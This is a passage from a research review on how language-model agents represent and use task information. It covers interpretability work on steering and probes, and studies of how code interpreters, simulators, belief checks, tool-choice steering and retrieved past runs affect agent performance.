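The model may also store the same information in several places. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another became more active. This and changes in the feed-forward layers restored about 70% of the lost effect in the middle of the network. Information can also be spread across tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that patching one token in Qwen3-235B had no meaningful effect, while patching the whole sequence did. This fits the grid result, where replacing the full 12-token window worked better, but that edit also replaced much other information that could influence the move.

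There is stronger evidence that researchers can choose the wrong direction when a better one exists at the same layer. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, such as whether to write in the past or present tense. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of its usable replies. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%, but steering with the average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. If the researchers had tried only the first direction, they might have concluded that the model barely used the information.

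Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined why a probe's direction can be a poor target for intervention in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They divided the activations of Gemma 2 9B into features and ranked them by how closely they matched a truthfulness probe, then separately by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that were important only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. A probe can therefore be accurate even when it relies mostly on features that have little effect on the answer.

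The last explanation is that the model has the information but doesn't use it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) argue for this in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, using questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, even though walking sounds sensible. Probes distinguished questions with such a hidden requirement from versions without it with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers then copied activations from a prompt that stated the requirement. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 for Qwen3-14B but made almost no difference for gpt-oss-20b.

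Li and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss-20b encodes the requirement but fails to pass it on to the decision. However, the probes may have detected differences in wording between the two versions of each question. The patching result doesn't support their conclusion either. By their definition, copying in the right activations should repair this kind of failure, but it didn't in gpt-oss-20b. The patch may have been at the wrong layer or token, or the model may need to reason in text before the requirement affects its answer.

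The remaining text and a poorly chosen direction would be enough to explain why the edits on the grid had weak effects, so we don't need to assume that the model ignores what it represents. The games provide better evidence of unused information, because comparing payoffs doesn't depend on any edit. To make an equally strong case from activations, researchers would first need an edit that reliably changes the same model's action at the same place. Okcu and colleagues note that no steering direction for gpt-oss-20b is yet known to work well enough to serve as that check.

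## How tools and retrieval affect task understanding

On the grid, adding one sentence to an agent's reasoning changed its move far more often than editing its activations did. Tools and retrieval also influence an agent through text. In retrieval, the harness searches a store of documents or past runs and inserts whatever looks relevant into the context. Neither tool use nor retrieval changes the language model's weights, so the agent retains what it learns this way only while the text, or a record of it, stays in the context.

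### Four effects

A tool can supply a missing fact, store state or perform computation, replace reasoning that the task requires, or mislead the agent. The following examples use the small grid.

| Effect | Example | The agent's own model of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a fact | An inspection tool reports that the door needs the key | Gains a precondition |
| Carries state or computation | The agent writes the rules into a program, which works out the route | Stays the same, because the agent already had the rules |
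| Replaces reasoning | A route planner returns one move at a time, and the agent obeys | Stays incomplete |
| Misleads | The harness retrieves a run from a grid with the key elsewhere | Gains a false belief, or plays no part because the agent copies the route |

New facts and misleading text can change an agent's model of the task, whereas delegating work to a tool can raise its success rate without changing that model. To test whether the model has changed, a researcher can switch the tool off, leave its earlier output in the context, and ask about a new case. For example, suppose a planning tool has guided an agent through a task that requires a key to open a locked door. An agent that has learned what the key does can still predict whether a step into a locked doorway would succeed, while one that only followed the planner's instructions may not be able to.

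### Better answers with weaker working

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes a failure called "Tool-Induced Myopia", in which a model narrows its reasoning to what its tool can compute. For example, a model with a Python interpreter may look for the minimum of an expression by trying many numbers, then report the smallest result without proving that no smaller value exists.

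One study tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems, with and without Python. The problems came from a collection of 1,679 that a language model had classified as problems where Python code is useful but not sufficient. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without Python, then with it.

| Measure | Average of seven models | o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% → 43.3% | 45.1% → 64.4% | 28.0% → 40.5% |
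| Reference steps missing from the solution | 46.2% → 48.8% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% → 52.8% |
| Step-level score | 76.7% → 71.1% | 73.6% → 67.9% | 77.9% → 57.8% |
| Share of comparisons won | 52.4% → 47.6% | 49.0% → 50.9% | 41.3% → 58.6% |

The last three measures cover only solutions with the right final answer. The step-level score comes from a small model trained to grade individual steps in mathematics. For the comparisons, GPT-5 judged which of a model's two solutions contained fewer errors.

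On average, Python improved final-answer accuracy but worsened all three measures of reasoning. However, the judge preferred the solutions that o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 wrote with Python, and these two models also gained the most correct answers from it. The preference was nearly a tie for o4-mini but clear for Claude Opus 4. Yet Claude Opus 4's step-level score fell by 20 points, which accounts for about half of the average drop. The judge's preference and the step-level score therefore conflict for the model that contributes most to the apparent decline.

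The step-level score is also a doubtful measure of reasoning. Without Python, GPT-4.1 mini scored 93.0% and GPT-5 only 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such graders have trouble with long solutions. Counting only correct solutions may also bias the score. The extra problems a model solves with Python are probably harder, and harder problems could lower its average even if it reasons as well as before.

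Reasoning looked worse in solutions with more tool calls, but difficult problems may cause both the poorer reasoning and the extra calls. The researchers also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found the failure in 54.3% of them. This figure doesn't show how common the failure is across all solutions, because they read only the high-risk ones.

All the measures depend on what the model wrote, and a model may leave out a derivation it could have given. With a one-sentence instruction to treat code results only as hints, GPT-4.1 produced solutions that the judge preferred to its ordinary Python solutions 52.7% of the time, but the model's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model to prefer solutions with fuller reasoning raised the judge's preference to 58.2% and the model's accuracy to 27.6%. Some of the missing reasoning therefore seems to result from habit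 rather than a lack of ability.

Skipping the proof does little harm if an agent needs only a number, but it does more if a later step depends on why the result holds. For example, an agent that found a minimum by trial and error has no basis for predicting how a small change to the problem would affect that minimum.

### Calculations too long to do in text

Some tasks require so much calculation that a model fails even when it knows the method. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built such a task from a hidden function that turns a row of bits into one output bit. The function has many terms, each with a switch and three other bits. A term equals 1 only if all four are 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1.

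The model receives the first g terms and 32 rows of inputs with their outputs. It has to find which three of 12 bits belong to the next term, out of 220 possible combinations. In a smaller example, the only known term consists of switch 1, bit 2 and bit 3. The next term contains two of five bits, and its switch is always on.

| Switch 1 | Bits 1 to 5 | Output | Known term | Next term must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
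| On | 0 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, the known term equals 1 but the output is 0, so the next term must also equal 1. Both its bits must then be among bits 2, 3 and 5, which are on. By the same reasoning, the bottom row limits them to bits 1, 3 and 5, so the next term contains bits 3 and 5.

The method is the same with 255 known terms, but about half of the switches are on in each row, so a solver has to evaluate roughly 4,000 terms, and one mistake can reverse the conclusion from a row.

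| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Both models could apply the method on their own when there were 15 known terms. With 255, they could no longer execute it reliably themselves, but they could still write a program that applied it. This is good evidence that they had the rules of the task right and needed the interpreter only to execute them.

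Koplow and colleagues also tested two small Qwen models after removing their code interpreter. The models first solved a step with 31 known terms by running code. The researchers then disabled execution, left the successful program and its output in the context, and gave the models new examples for the next step. Across 500 trials per model, neither got more than 0.4% right, about the same as guessing, even with three chances to revise the answer.

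The code therefore did more than show the models the right method or give them time to reconsider. But the models could have understood the program and still failed, because running it by hand meant evaluating about 500 terms without a mistake. A fairer test of understanding would use a new problem with only two or three known terms.

These results are compatible with those on competition mathematics. Calculation fully determines the next term of the circuit, so a model can delegate all of it without losing anything. A proof, however, needs an argument that covers every case, which trying examples can't supply.

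*Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often do much of their thinking first and then call a tool to confirm it. Runs that used more computing resources tended to contain worse reasoning, although hard problems could again explain both.

In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. Every model divided problems into sub-goals, regardless of performance. Training on examples of such habits improved two of three models, which suggests that the habits contribute to success.

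### Simulators as tools

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) offered a simulator to nine models that can process images. In the agent tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in or pushing boxes onto targets, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Its predictions were therefore always right, unlike those of language models trained as simulators.

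The table gives results for five of the nine models, averaged over four kinds of agent task.

| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |

Access to perfect predictions lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and slightly improved two. Agents did even worse when they were required to simulate before acting. On questions about images, where a video generator supplied the predictions, most models used it less than 10% of the time, GPT-5 never used it, and overall accuracy barely changed.

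Qian and colleagues report that agents misused a simulator's predictions in about 15% of cases. In the agent tasks, they often simulated the same plans repeatedly without making progress, or misread the results. Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured. Comparing several actions would have been more useful, since a correct prediction about one action doesn't show whether another would have been better.

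Part of the decline may occur because simulating leaves agents fewer turns to act. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, each simulated action uses one of the agent's limited turns. An agent that simulates every move can therefore take only half as many real actions, and may run out of turns even if it understands every prediction. A version that didn't count simulations toward the limit would separate the effect of lost turns from the effect of using the results poorly.

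The largest gain, GPT-5's rise from 77% to 89% success on the frozen lake, is also hard to interpret because GPT-5 used the simulator in only 20% of those runs. The simulator could explain the whole gain only if it turned failure into success in more than half of the runs in which GPT-5 used it. These models are no longer current, so the results are weak evidence about how the best agents of late 2026 would use a simulator.

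### Checking beliefs against the environment

An agent can also use a tool to check whether its beliefs are still true. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied an agent that keeps a written record of its environment and can check one entry at a time. A check always returns the true value and corrects the entry, but it uses a step.

Their method, EnvProbe, gives each entry i at time t a priority

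ρᵢ(t) = cᵢ + dᵢ(t) + sᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t).

Here c is the entry's importance to the task, d is its relevance to the next planned action, s is the estimated time since the last check, and u is the agent's stated uncertainty. The agent checks the entry with the highest priority if that priority exceeds a threshold and the agent has checks left.

On tasks where tools depended on one another, 43.1% of the record was correct at the end with the full formula, compared with 31.3% when the agent checked at fixed intervals. This rose to 48.8% when the formula left out uncertainty and to 49.1% when it used only importance and relevance. The agent's estimate of its uncertainty was therefore a poor guide to where the errors were.

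Song and Cai also give a general reason not to rely on stated uncertainty. Suppose ten entries are wrong and the agent is confident about six of them. If it checks only the entries it is unsure about, it can correct at most four errors, however many checks it makes.

A more accurate record did not always lead to more success. Leaving out uncertainty made the record more accurate but reduced task success from 20.5% to 8.2%, probably because the agent spent more of its steps on checks. An agent needs the entries that affect its next action to be right, but it can still succeed when many others are wrong.

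The evidence that checking is better than not checking is weaker. The main comparisons are with checks at fixed intervals. On spatial tasks, an agent that never checked ended with 38.7% of its record correct, compared with 35.2% for an agent that checked whatever it was least sure about. Checking one entry takes up a step that could have been used for an ordinary action, whose result might have corrected other entries. An agent that could check many entries in one step would face much less of a trade-off. All the experiments used GPT-4o mini, which is a small, old model.

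### Detecting the need for a tool

An agent has to recognise that it needs a tool before it can benefit from one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six models on arithmetic, factual questions and tracing code. They had each model answer without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed. A linear probe predicted whether a tool was necessary from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96.

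The same models called tools far more often than they needed to. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models have information about when they need a tool but fail to use it.

Much of this information is probably available from the wording of the request. The easy tasks included sums such as 20 + 20, while the hard ones included calculations with numbers in the trillions. The probe also worked within each of the three difficulty levels, with an AUROC of at least 0.83, so it detected more than a task's level. But a classifier trained only on the request text would show how much the activations add. The extra calls may not be mistakes, because the default prompt didn't mention that calls had a cost.

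Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the model's opening sentence, which stated either that it could solve the problem directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The probe's information is therefore useful, but it took effect through an inserted sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that information without such a sentence.

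Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool was less successful. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to write a valid call.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained separate probes to predict whether a model needed a tool and whether it would call one. Whether the model would call a tool was easiest to decode in the later layers, near the end of the prompt. A model's next output is usually easiest to decode there, so the result locates the decision without explaining why the model makes it.

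### Detecting and changing the choice of tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues studied which tool a model picks in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026). They averaged the activations from two or three example requests for each tool to get a "tool vector", and predicted that a new request would need the tool whose vector was most similar to the request's activations. To change the model's choice from tool a to tool b, they added a multiple of the difference between the two tools' vectors to the activations at the last token of the prompt.

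With 15 tools, steering made eight models name the new tool in 56% to 78% of cases. Without steering, they named it in at most 1% of cases, and random directions of the same length switched at most 3 of 210 pairs. Steering had a much clearer effect here than on the grid. One likely reason is that the prompt made the models write the tool's name immediately, so they had no reasoning text to reread after the edit.

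Steering at the last layer may only make the tool's name more likely. To test this, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering direction that directly raises the scores of tool names. Almost no switches in tool choice remained at the last layer, but 92% to 100% remained at selected middle layers in three models. The direction therefore also influences the choice before the model has turned it into a word.

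Predicting the right tool is weaker evidence, because a separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well. In another control, reordering the list of tools sometimes changed a model's choice for the same request. For Gemma 3 4B, the prediction from the activations matched the choice made with the current order 172 times and the choice made with the other order 75 times. There was no clear result for the other two models. The vectors may therefore mostly detect the topic of the request.

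Choosing a suitable tool also requires little understanding of what it does. A model can match a question about rain to `get_weather` by the tool's name alone. These experiments don't test whether the model knows a tool's preconditions or knows if the tool's effects can be undone.

### Copying past runs

Many harnesses save an agent's past runs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents, one that queried patient records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified network attacks. The more similar a new task was to a retrieved one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output, a pattern they call "experience-following".

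Similar tasks often have similar solutions, so this correlation alone isn't evidence of blind copying. The effects of saving flawed runs are more informative. The success rates below are for agents based on GPT-4o mini.

| What the harness saves | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
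| Runs that an automatic evaluator accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that agree with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every run made two of the agents clearly worse than saving none. When the store contained flawed examples, performance stayed low even if the retrieved task closely resembled the new one. An agent with a good model of its task should notice that a stored solution is wrong and reject it. These agents often seem to have repeated the error, which the harness could then save for later runs to retrieve.

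Careful selection more than doubled success on questions about patient records, but this doesn't show that the agent understood the records better, because retrieving a correct solution to a nearly identical question may be enough to produce the gain. The best selection method also used the correct answers, which a harness seldom has in ordinary use.

Changing one rule between the stored task and the new one would help distinguish copying from understanding. On the small grid, the harness could retrieve a successful run with the key at (1, 2) when the key is now at (2, 2). An agent that uses the old run to learn that the door needs a key would adapt its route, while one that copies the moves would fail like the agent with the memorised route.

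### Retrieved documents and learned knowledge

Retrieved text can also conflict with what a model learned in training. *ReDeEP* (2024) examined this conflict in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It focused on attention heads that copy information from the documents and feed-forward layers that add knowledge stored in the weights. When a model gave an unsupported answer, those heads used the documents less accurately and those layers added more stored knowledge than when the model knew the true answer.

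An agent might retrieve a manual for a new version of a program whose commands differ from those in its training data. If the agent relies on its stored knowledge instead, it will use the old commands even though the right ones are in its context. However, *ReDeEP* studied single answers, not sequences of actions.

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) measured how far different documents move a model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Unrelated documents moved them a lot and relevant ones only a little. Large movements usually came with a refusal to answer. With an unrelated document in the prompt, Gemma 3 27B declined 97.6% of trivia questions it could answer without any document. The version without instruction training still answered 89.4% of such questions correctly.

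Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents mostly confirm what the model already knows, but this is doubtful for questions it couldn't answer without them. On those questions, a relevant document raised Gemma's accuracy from zero to 65.2%, so a small movement in the activations can reflect the fact the model needed. The large movements may also be weak evidence about understanding, because Yeh and Li compared activations at the final layer, which determine the next word, and a refusal starts with different words from an answer.

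No published study appears to have measured how retrieval changes an agent's internal model of its task. Xiong and colleagues measured outputs, while the studies of activations used questions with no environment to act in. A direct experiment could give the agent a retrieved record of a past run that implies, but never states, that a door needs a key. Probes could then test whether the agent's activations on grids with new layouts encode that stepping into the doorway would fail. A past run of equal length without a door would serve as a control. Patching the activations from one condition into the other would test whether the agent uses what it inferred.
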